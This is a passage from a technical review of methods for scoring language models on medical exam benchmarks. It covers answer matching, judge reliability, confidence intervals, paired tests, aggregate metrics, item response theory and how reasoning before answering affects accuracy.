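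They first tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, where a program could check the free-form answers. The table shows how well each way of scoring Qwen2.5-7B agreed with that check, measured by Scott's π. Scott's π is calculated like Cohen's kappa, except that it estimates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled label frequencies.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
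| Answer matching by Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, with options hidden from the prompt | 0.07 |

A small model given the reference answer did much better than a very large one without it. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer unaided, so the low figure for multiple choice doesn't mean the letters were misread.

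The options in a multiple-choice question can give clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. When they removed the options from a suitable subset of GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to consider.

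The method needs questions with one correct answer that a reader can identify without the options. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the questions they reviewed, and many medical questions would probably not meet this requirement either. A model might answer the question about the cause of the woman's anaemia with "heavy menstrual bleeding". This is sensible because the bleeding probably caused the iron deficiency, but a matcher comparing it with "iron deficiency" could mark it wrong. Showing the model the four options removes this ambiguity. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague replies or several answers at once.

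Testers have to check any judge against human graders. For questions with free-form answers, Chandak and colleagues graded 800 replies by hand, using web searches and calculators, and found that recent matchers agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by the strongest ones came from accepting wrong replies.

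Simple percentage agreement can be misleading. On a test where 90% of replies are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with humans 90% of the time, although its Scott's π is about zero. Sample size also matters. *MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025), a test of searching for medical facts online, reports 98% agreement between GPT-4.1 mini and two human annotators on a 50-question set. If that figure comes from 50 judgements, there was one disagreement, and the judge's true error rate could still be about 10%.

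Showing that one judge model is accurate provides little evidence that another is. Jo and colleagues had several models grade the same Qwen3-32B answers to general-knowledge questions, using the same instructions. The measured accuracy was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B. In a sample of 100 replies, Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 that humans accepted.

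Warner and colleagues used two language models to judge answers in almost every open-ended dataset in Medmarks, to reduce the influence of either model's biases. GPT-5 mini was usually one of them, but for a dataset of diagnostic cases they chose GPT-5 nano because their human graders preferred it. They noticed that some recent judge models have enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers. These corrections may make individual verdicts fairer, but the score then depends on the judge's medical knowledge as well as the reference answers.

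### Which method suits which test

| Setting | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, with access to token probabilities | Log-probability scoring | Whether the model would write the same letter |
| Answer-only, without access to token probabilities | Output constrained to one option letter | Accuracy with and without the constraint |
| Chain of thought or built-in reasoning | Free reasoning, then a constrained answer or regeneration by the same model | Unfinished reasoning, and letters that differ from the stated answer |
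| Existing outputs in many formats | Trained extractor such as xFinder | A human-read sample from each setting, especially replies with no valid answer |
| Questions that make sense without options | Answer matching with the reference answer | Whether only one answer is correct, and how often the matcher accepts wrong replies |
| Open-ended tasks with several acceptable answers | Judges with a list of acceptable answers or a marking scheme | Chance-corrected agreement with clinicians |

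## Accuracy, its uncertainty and fair comparison

Once every question has a score of 1 or 0, accuracy is the average of those scores. For N questions, where sᵢ is the score on question i,

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

The result depends on whether N includes the misses, the outputs from which the program extracted no answer.

### Accuracy and coverage

Some researchers leave misses out and report accuracy among answered questions. Readers then also need the coverage, which is the share of questions with an extracted answer:

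accuracy among answered questions = right answers / answered questions

coverage = answered questions / N

If misses score 0, the product of these two figures is the ordinary accuracy. Suppose two models take the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 780 | 680 |
| Wrong | 220 | 170 |
| Misses | 0 | 150 |
| Coverage | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 78% | 80% |
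| Accuracy over all questions | 78% | 68% |

Dropping the misses puts Model Y ahead, although it gave 100 fewer right answers. Dropping them may also make Model Y's test easier, if they are mostly on hard questions.

Replacing Model Y's 150 misses with random guesses among four options would add about 37 right answers and raise its accuracy from 68% to about 72%.

If a model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

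k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

An accuracy of 47.6% would then correspond to identifying the right answer to about 30% of the questions and guessing on the rest. This is only a rough guide, because a model that can't identify the right answer can often still rule out an option or two. Random guessing also doesn't always score exactly 25%. On 100 questions, it would score between roughly 17% and 33% about 95% of the time, so a score of 30% on a small MMLU subject is poor evidence of any knowledge.

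### The margin of error

A different set of equally good questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error then estimates how far the score typically falls from the accuracy on the whole pool. For scores of 0 and 1 with a measured accuracy p, it is

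SE = √(p(1 − p)/N),

and an approximate 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE.

For a model that gets 90% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,273), or 0.84 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. On a set of 500 questions, such as the PubMedQA test set, the same score has a margin of 2.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

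This simple interval fails on small sets and near 100%. If a model gets every question right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, as if the score were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible true accuracy θ would produce. It contains every θ for which the measured score is at most z standard errors away, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Its two ends are the solutions of

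(p − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/N,

which are

[p + z²/2N ± (z/2N)√(4Np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/N).

| Result | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of 1,273 | 88.4% to 91.6% | 88.2% to 91.5% |
| 90% of 500 | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| 99 of 100 | 97.0% to 101.0% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

The choice of confidence interval hardly matters for MedQA, but it does for a near-perfect score on a small set. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which performed well even on very small sets.

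Both formulas in the table assume that the questions are independent. Several questions about one patient record are not, because a model that misreads the record may get them all wrong. Nor are several versions of the same question. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE(grouped) = √(SE² + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one.

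### Different questions and different runs

A model that picks its tokens partly at random can also get different scores on the same questions from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. If pᵢ is the model's probability of answering question i correctly, and p is the average of these probabilities, then

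p(1 − p) = (variance of pᵢ across questions) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The first part of the variance comes from the choice of questions, and the second from random variation between runs. Suppose a model is always right on 80% of questions and right half the time on the other 20%. Its accuracy is 90%, and the two parts are 0.04 and 0.05. Averaging several runs shrinks only the second part. On 1,273 questions, the margin of error would fall from 1.6 points for one run to 1.3 for the average of four, and it would stay above 1.1 however many runs were averaged.

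Researchers who repeat a test and report only the spread between runs leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Warner and colleagues ran three leading models repeatedly on M-ARC, a set of 100 medical questions, with the options in the same order each time. Each model's best and worst runs differed by two or three points. But a score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points, so the spread between runs is a poor guide to how the model would do on another 100 questions. The spread is the right measure only when researchers are interested in those particular questions, for example when they want to know whether a model would reliably pass one year's examination.

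Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between runs, but it can also change what the test measures. Miller describes a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 100%. At normal temperature the model averages 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, and its accuracy rises to 75%. Miller recommends averaging several runs instead. For answer-only tests, researchers can also score each question by the probability of the correct letter, which would be 0.62 for the earlier anaemia question. This eliminates the variation between runs without changing the temperature.

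### Two settings, one set of questions

When researchers test two prompts on the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores and an easy one to raise both. The formula for the variance of the difference takes this into account:

variance of (p₁ − p₂) = (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)/N,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the question scores under each prompt and C is their covariance, which is positive when the two prompts tend to succeed on the same questions. An unpaired test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated and leaves out C, so it usually overstates the uncertainty and can miss a real difference.

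McNemar's test is the standard paired test for scores of 0 and 1. The comparison of prompts by Sadanandan and Behzadan shows how it works. They tested MedGemma on 4,183 MedMCQA questions, once with a prompt for the letter alone and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. They report the two counts of changed results, and the other two follow approximately from the accuracies:

| | Chain of thought right | Chain of thought wrong |
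|---|---|---|
| Letter alone right | about 1,240 | 750 |
| Letter alone wrong | 512 | about 1,680 |

Chain-of-thought prompting turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right. The net loss is 238 questions, or 5.7 percentage points.

The test uses only the 1,262 questions on which the two results differ. If neither prompt were better, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The expected count on each side would be 631, with a standard deviation of √1,262/2, or about 17.8. The observed 750 is 119 above that, or 6.7 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of this figure. With b and c for the two counts,

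χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 238²/1,262 ≈ 45.

Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). Doing so here gives 44.5. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the prompts were equally good, a value of 45 or more would occur by chance about twice in 100 billion tests.

The paired comparison gives a 95% confidence interval for the loss of 4.0 to 7.3 points, a margin of about 1.7. An unpaired comparison would have a margin of 2.1. Both intervals exclude zero, but if the difference had been 1.9 points, only the paired interval would have excluded it.

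Combining pairing with repeated runs makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models. Wang considers models that score about 50% on a coding test with 164 problems. The gap between two models must be at least 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 points in a paired one averaged over many runs.

For small counts, researchers should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method solves eight that the old method failed and fails one that the old method solved. Nine fair coin tosses would split eight to one or more unevenly about 3.9% of the time, so the gain is just significant at the 5% level.

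Comparing many prompts also makes false positives more likely. Ten prompts form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would look significant at the 5% level even if all ten prompts were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied it, and the drop in accuracy from chain-of-thought prompting remained significant.

A statistically significant result shows only that the recorded scores differ by more than chance would explain. The lower score may be due to worse answers or to answers that the program failed to read.

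A paired test requires each model's score on every question, but most papers publish only totals. Stanford AIMS is an exception and provides right or wrong marks for 13 models on each of 1,000 MedMCQA questions.

### Combining question sets

Researchers can combine results from several question sets by averaging the accuracies, which gives every set equal weight, or by pooling the questions, which gives every question equal weight. The two methods can rank models differently, as in this invented example:

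| Question set | Questions | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 90% | 86% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 70% | 72% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 78% | 78% |
| Average of the three accuracies | | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy over all pooled questions | 5,956 | 74.9% | 75.5% |

MedMCQA supplies 70% of the pooled questions, so Model W's small lead there outweighs its larger deficit on MedQA. Weighting each dataset equally is better for comparing models across different kinds of question, but it gives the noisy result from a small dataset as much influence as any other.

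A similar problem arises within PubMedQA, where "yes" is correct five times as often as "maybe". Macro-F1 gives the three labels equal weight. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with that correct answer that the model labels correctly. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

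Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores. Suppose a 500-question set has 276 "yes", 169 "no" and 55 "maybe" answers, in line with the shares in the expert-labelled data. A model that gets every "yes" and "no" right but answers "yes" whenever the correct answer is "maybe" has an accuracy of 89%. Its F1 scores are 0.91 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for "maybe", so its macro-F1 is 0.64. A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 55.2% and a macro-F1 of 0.24.

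Macro-F1 reveals when a model never gives an uncertain answer, but a third of the score depends on 55 questions. The standard error formula for accuracy doesn't apply to macro-F1, because F1 is not an average of per-question scores. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for F1.

Mean win rate avoids averaging accuracies altogether. Warner and colleagues compare each model with every other model on each dataset, and count 1 for a higher score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a lower one. The average of these values is the model's win rate on that dataset, WR. The overall figure weights each dataset by the logarithm of its number of questions N:

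mean win rate = Σ log(N) × WR / Σ log(N), summed over datasets.

The logarithm keeps large sets from dominating. HEAD-QA, a set of 12,800 Spanish examination questions, is 128 times as large as M-ARC but has only about twice the weight.

Mean win rate hides the size of the differences between models, because a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20. It also depends on which other models are included. Suppose Model V scores 90% on one set and 70% on another, while Model W scores 89% and 80%. With the sets weighted equally, both models have a mean win rate of 0.5. If a third model with scores of 50% and 75% is added, Model W rises to 0.75 and Model V stays at 0.5, although their scores have not changed.

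Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest mean win rate, 0.66, on the Medmarks benchmarks that need no judge. By the formula, it lost to about a third of the other models and configurations on a typical dataset, which seems too often for the overall leader. The paper describes comparing models by their dataset scores, but a question-by-question comparison could explain the low figure, because frequent ties would pull all the win rates towards 0.5.

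### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every question equal weight, although some questions reveal more about a model's ability than others. Item response theory, which test developers use for human examinations, estimates the properties of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In the version that Luo and colleagues applied to their 71 models, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

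P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If two models have abilities 0 and 1 and a question has difficulty 0.5, their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 73% when a is 2. When a is 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, so the question is much less useful for telling which model is better.

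When every language model takes the same questions, the ability estimate in this statistical model depends on the answers only through the summed discrimination (a) of the questions answered correctly. A language model that gets only one question right, with a = 2, ranks above one that gets only two others right, with a = 1 and a = 0.5. Luo and colleagues write that right answers to hard, highly discriminating questions raise the estimate more, but difficulty does not affect an answer's weight in this case. Difficulty does matter when language models take different questions, or when researchers predict answers to new ones.

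The researchers drew 100 questions for each of 11 medical topics from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. They kept the 645 that seemed to measure the same ability as the other questions on their topic, and fitted a separate statistical model for each topic. Ranking the LLMs by average ability across topics gives a similar order to ranking them by accuracy, but not an identical one. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks above GPT-5 Nano on ability, although its accuracy is lower (58.0% compared with 61.2%).

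To test the method, they estimated the question properties from 57 models and the abilities of the other 14 from 80% of the questions. They then predicted those 14 models' results on the remaining questions, and 83.3% of the predictions were correct. This figure is hard to judge without a simpler method for comparison, such as predicting that a model will answer a question correctly if most models do.

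They also checked which ranking agreed better with other medical evaluations, including expert preferences and safety tests. Across six evaluations, the item response theory ranking agreed better than the accuracy ranking on four and tied on two. None of the differences was significant by itself, and if the two rankings were equally good, one of them would win all four untied comparisons by chance one time in eight. The six exclude four evaluations on which the correlations were not statistically significant, and accuracy did better on one of those, which tested clinical note writing. The evidence leans slightly towards item response theory.

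The topic results may be more useful. GPT-5 led in eight of the 11 topics, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, about tenth overall, had a much higher estimate than GPT-5 in communication skills (2.04 against 1.05). This gap is uncertain because only 31 communication questions passed the screening.

More than half of the top 30 models did no better on "extremely easy" questions than on "easy" ones. OpenAI's Codex Mini, for example, got 88.5% of the "extremely easy" questions right and 98.1% of the "easy" ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that such models respond to the surface form of a question, but there is probably a simpler explanation. If about 85% of models get a question right regardless of their ability, the formula gives it a low discrimination (a) and therefore an extremely low difficulty (b). Strong models would then do worse on the "extremely easy" questions because answering them correctly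 barely depends on ability.

The estimates of each question's two properties also rest on only 71 answers at most, many of them from closely related models. Wang cites earlier studies in which item response theory worked poorly for language models, and argues that variation between runs makes it hard to learn much from a few questions. The difficulty values describe what is hard for models, which may differ from what is hard for people.

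### Why a pass mark means less for a model

The 95% confidence interval for Codex's 60.2% on MedQA runs from 57.5% to 62.9%, so the result doesn't show that its true accuracy was above the pass mark of about 60%. The score also came from combining 100 outputs per question, while a human candidate answers once.

Examiners set the pass mark for a different examination from MedQA, which mixes sources and has had options deleted. Real examinations can also have scoring rules that plain accuracy does not reflect. For example, some clinical questions in Japan carry triple weight.

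The larger difference is that a pass implies wider competence in a human candidate but not in a model. Examiners can test only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but they can rely on it because candidates have been through medical school and supervised work with patients, where people who learn the tested material usually learn much else. The topic estimates from Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can be strong in one area and weak in another. Kimi K2, for example, scored 2.04 in communication but 0.58 in questions on the lungs and kidneys. Across 14 models, they also found no significant relationship between rank on the examination questions and rank at summarising medical notes, and the estimated correlation was slightly negative.

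## What reasoning before answering adds to exam accuracy

Reasoning before answering raises most models' scores on medical examinations, but the gain varies widely. Prompts to think step by step did little for a 2022 OpenAI model and added a few points for most of the models in a 2024 comparison. Built-in reasoning has added up to 12 points for small models on a general test, but one to three points for models that already score about 95% on medical questions.

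### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Liévin and colleagues began their tests in 2022 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. They compared an answer-only prompt with five chain-of-thought cues, using the two-call scheme described earlier.

| Question set | Answer-only | Chain of thought (average of five cues) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 46.0% | 46.1% | +0.1 |
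| MedMCQA | 44.0% | 40.4% | −3.6 |
| PubMedQA | 73.2% | 59.9% | −13.3 |

Reasoning made no difference on MedQA and lowered the other two scores. On PubMedQA, the chain-of-thought average was less than five points above the score for always answering yes. InstructGPT gained 1.1 points on MedQA, or about 14 of the 1,273 questions, with the original cue alone, "Let's think step by step". This gain is well within the margin of error.

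The medical expert who read 50 of these chains found an incorrect reasoning step in 29 of the 34 that led to wrong answers, and wrong or insufficient knowledge in 25 of those 34. Only two of the 16 chains that led to right answers contained an incorrect step.

A long explanation gives an unreliable model more chances to make a mistake. If a question takes four steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), compared with 92% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. This is a crude calculation because a model can correct a mistake or reach the right option by luck, but it suggests why the same prompt could help a stronger model but not a weak one.

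In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA, almost the same as Med-PaLM 2's score. Liévin and colleagues list only one overall score for each model, which does not show how much reasoning contributed.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, report scores with and without reasoning for seven models. They also used two calls, and they prompted the model to go through all the choices in detail. They tested the models on MedQA and on 1,524 cases from the Clinical Challenge series of the medical journal JAMA, which consists of real cases selected for their difficulty.

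| Model | MedQA, answer-only | MedQA, chain of thought | JAMA, answer-only | JAMA, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 82.6% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.7% | 78.8% | 66.1% | 64.2% |
| Meerkat 7B | 64.2% | 68.9% | 46.0% | 49.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.7% | 57.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 53.0% | 54.4% | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| MedAlpaca 13B | 45.2% | 44.7% | 36.5% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.5% | 40.2% | 44.4% | 40.9% |

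On MedQA with four options, six of the seven models scored higher when they reasoned before answering. The average gain across all seven, including MedAlpaca's small loss, was 2.2 points. Only GPT-4 and Meerkat gained more than the margin of error for an unpaired comparison, which is about 3.1 points for GPT-4 and 3.7 for Meerkat. Some of the other gains may also be real, because a paired comparison would have a narrower margin.

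The gains were larger when Chen and colleagues used the version of MedQA with all five original options. The average gain rose to 3.1 points, and GPT-3.5 gained 6.8. Reasoning may help more when there is another plausible wrong option to rule out.

On the JAMA cases, only GPT-3.5 and Meerkat improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that these cases are harder for models to reason about than examination questions. The missing images may also matter, because reasoning cannot recover a finding that appears only in a photograph. The researchers left the images out to test text models, and ophthalmology and dermatology, which depend heavily on what the doctor sees, supply more cases than most other fields.

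Results on a third set, 308 recent practice questions from the study site Medbullets, fell in between. When the questions had four answer options, reasoning before answering raised accuracy for four models, lowered it for two and left one unchanged. Meerkat, one of the four that improved, answered only one more question correctly.

Meerkat and MedAlpaca are both small medical models, but only Meerkat became much more accurate when prompted to reason before answering. Its developers had trained it on synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, while MedAlpaca's had not. Such training seems to help a model benefit from prompts that ask for reasoning.

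### Prompted reasoning in newer models

*Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese* (Abrantes, 2025) tested two stronger models on 148 text-only questions from the 2023 examination for entry to specialist training. Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference to their accuracy.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 86.5% | 78.4% |
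| Brief instruction | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Long instruction | 87.2% | 79.1% |
| Chain of thought | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Prompt that the model writes for itself | 83.1% | 71.6% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o answered 132 of 148 questions correctly, compared with 131 with the brief instruction, and Llama answered 116, compared with 118. No difference between two prompts for the same model was statistically significant. Abrantes describes the figures as averages over five runs, but all ten correspond to a whole number of questions, which would rarely happen with averages of five runs. They may come from a single run or a vote.

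This comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning. All five prompts required a final line with the answer, but none forbade an explanation before it. GPT-4o may have reasoned even when given the brief instruction, in which case the chain-of-thought prompt would have added little.

Cirkel and colleagues forbade explanations in the main condition of their German study, where every model had to return one letter. They repeated the test with a two-call chain of thought for the three models without built-in reasoning: Google's Gemma 3, Mistral's Ministral 3 and Mistral Large 3. All three scored higher with reasoning on both examinations, and Ministral 3, the smallest, gained the most. Reasoning helped even Mistral Large 3, which without it had already answered 94.45% of the text-only questions correctly in the first examination and 93.16% in the second.

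Some of these gains could come from better-formatted replies. The extraction program converted each reply to capitals and took the first letter from A to E. Applied literally, this rule would extract D from "Die Antwort ist B" ("The answer is B"), because "Die" starts with D. A model that replied with a sentence instead of the single letter requested would then lose points in the answer-only condition. In the chain-of-thought condition, the model only had to choose a letter in the second call, so it may have followed the format more often.

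### Built-in reasoning

Some models let users switch built-in reasoning on and off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. Jo and colleagues did this for five models on all of MMLU. The table also shows the gain measured with answer regeneration, the second call in which the model restates its answer.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, best extraction rule | Gain (points) | Gain with regeneration (points) |
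|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4% | 82.1% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7% | 83.8% | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 82.1% | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 77.6% | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.0% | 64.8% | 11.8 | 15.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from prompts, but the scoring method changed along with the reasoning. The program used log-probability scoring when reasoning was off and searched the text for answer patterns when it was on. Regeneration allows a closer comparison because it also uses letter probabilities, although it can add answers to unfinished reasoning. All five models gained under both pattern searching and regeneration.

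The gains on medical questions alone may be smaller, since MMLU also covers mathematics and physics, where a model has more to work out. The two DeepSeek R1 models in the table may also do unusually badly with reasoning off, because their developers trained them to reason before answering.

Warner and colleagues compared two versions of the same model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. They report each version's mean win rate, which is the weighted share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. The table also lists the hours each version took on a high-end graphics processor.

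| Model | Win rate, instruction version | Win rate, reasoning version | Hours, instruction version | Hours, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.532 | 0.559 | 14.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.569 | 0.589 | 18.6 | 77.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.456 | 0.507 | 9.3 | 81.9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.393 | 0.374 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.444 | 0.438 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.476 | 0.481 | 12.7 | 7.4 |

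The reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo had higher win rates. Warner and colleagues write that Ministral's reasoning versions did worse on almost all datasets, although the 14B reasoning version has a slightly higher overall win rate. They could not tell why, but suggest that the reasoning versions may have had too little training or may have lost some of the model's earlier knowledge.

Another possible explanation is that Ministral's reasoning versions may have done little reasoning in this test. Reasoning normally takes much longer, and the Qwen3 and Olmo reasoning versions needed between two and nine times as many processor hours as their counterparts. Ministral's needed only about half to two-thirds as many. These hours are a rough guide, since the researchers did not have time to tune the software for every model. If Ministral's versions did little reasoning, the result is weak evidence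 about whether reasoning would help them.

Warner and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step where a benchmark's own prompt did not specify an output format, so many of the instruction versions' answers probably followed a visible chain of thought. The gains for Qwen3 and Olmo therefore show what training adds to prompting, rather than the difference between reasoning and answering immediately.

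Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, tested a more recent model on 193 questions from a sample paper for MRCP Part 1, a British examination for doctors training in internal medicine. They asked GPT-5.2 each question three times in ChatGPT's fast mode, Instant, and three times in Thinking, a mode that reasons longer. Instant was right in 549 of 579 attempts (94.8%) and Thinking in 563 (97.2%).

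This difference is statistically significant in one analysis but not in another. Diyasena and colleagues first counted a question as correct if a mode got it right at least twice. The two modes then differed on only seven questions, and Thinking did better on six of them. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time. When the researchers analysed every attempt and accounted for questions being repeated, the odds of a right answer were 1.92 times as high with Thinking (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 3.24). The second analysis is more sensitive because it also counts questions that Instant got right twice and Thinking three times.

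Instant also explained its answers, and neither mode was instructed to reply with only a letter. The 2.4-point difference therefore measures the value of longer reasoning, and an answer-only setting might have scored lower than Instant.

The German study did not test its leading models without reasoning, so their scores with reasoning have no matched comparison. Cirkel and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.4 only at the highest and medium settings.

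### Levels of effort

Warner and colleagues ran two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | gpt-oss 20b, win rate | gpt-oss 20b, hours | gpt-oss 120b, win rate | gpt-oss 120b, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.482 | 1.1 | 0.552 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 0.520 | 2.8 | 0.577 | 5.5 |
| High | 0.536 | 22.2 | 0.587 | 39.0 |

More effort helped both models, with diminishing returns. For the larger model, moving from low to medium effort roughly doubled the processor time and raised the win rate by 0.025. Moving from medium to high took seven times as long and added only 0.009. The smaller model at high effort ranked below the larger one at low effort, despite taking more than eight times as long.

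GPT-5 shows a similar pattern in eye medicine. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* used 260 questions from a paid question bank, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% |

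GPT-5 got four more questions right at high reasoning effort than at low, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano got 15 more right. The prompt asked for a one-sentence justification after the answer letter and ruled out step-by-step text, so almost all the reasoning must have taken place before the visible reply.

These figures don't cover the step from almost no reasoning to a little, which might matter most. The researchers dropped minimal effort from the main test after trying it on 26 questions, where it was the worst setting for all three models.

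### Recall and multi-step questions

A common explanation for the uneven gains is that reasoning helps with multi-step questions but not with those that only test recall. A model asked which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy has little to work out. But if a question describes a woman with anaemia and asks for the next investigation, the model has to identify iron deficiency, consider likely sources of blood loss and choose a test. Once it has written "iron deficiency", it can use those words when choosing the test.

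The MRCP results fit this explanation. Diyasena and colleagues sorted the questions by the skill they test, and the table groups their nine categories into three:

| What the question is about | Attempts per mode | Right with Instant | Right with Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and signs, diagnosis, investigation | 213 | 188 (88.3%) | 202 (94.8%) |
| Mechanisms and causes of disease | 252 | 248 (98.4%) | 248 (98.4%) |
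| Management, complications, prognosis, prevention | 114 | 113 (99.1%) | 113 (99.1%) |

Thinking's entire net gain of 14 right answers came from questions about interpreting a patient's condition. But Instant made only five errors on the other questions, so Thinking could not have gained much there. The 14 answers also come from only a few questions, because the researchers asked each question three times.

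The early MedMCQA result fits too, since the questions are short and many ask for a single fact. When Liévin and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to the answer-only prompt, InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 46.7%, whereas reasoning before answering had lowered it to 40.4%. Missing facts seem to have been a bigger problem for this model than a lack of reasoning steps.

Results on MedXpertQA, the set of expert-level questions, fit less well. Florea and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 26.3 points on questions labelled as reasoning and by 25.3 points on those labelled as understanding. These gaps are almost the same, although the researchers take them as a sign that GPT-5 gains most on complex questions. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are also different models, so better knowledge could explain much of both gaps.

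Warner and colleagues found that more reasoning effort helped gpt-oss on every dataset except PubMedQA and a test of whether models recognise that none of the listed options is right. The gains therefore seem to extend to MedConceptsQA, which asks what diagnosis codes mean and relies mostly on memory. Reasoning may help a model remember, for example by bringing up neighbouring codes that rule out some of the options.

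An examination's categories are a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong. Step 1 of the US licensing examination relies mainly on textbook knowledge, while Steps 2 and 3 require more clinical reasoning. Yet when Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer MedQA questions without written reasoning, it did just as well on the clinical ones, scoring 77.8% on Step 1 questions and 79.6% on Step 2 and 3 questions, perhaps because it had learned common presentations as thoroughly as textbook facts.

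The number of steps is probably part of the explanation, but reasoning also depends on having the right facts. That would explain why reasoning hardly improved accuracy on the long, difficult JAMA cases.

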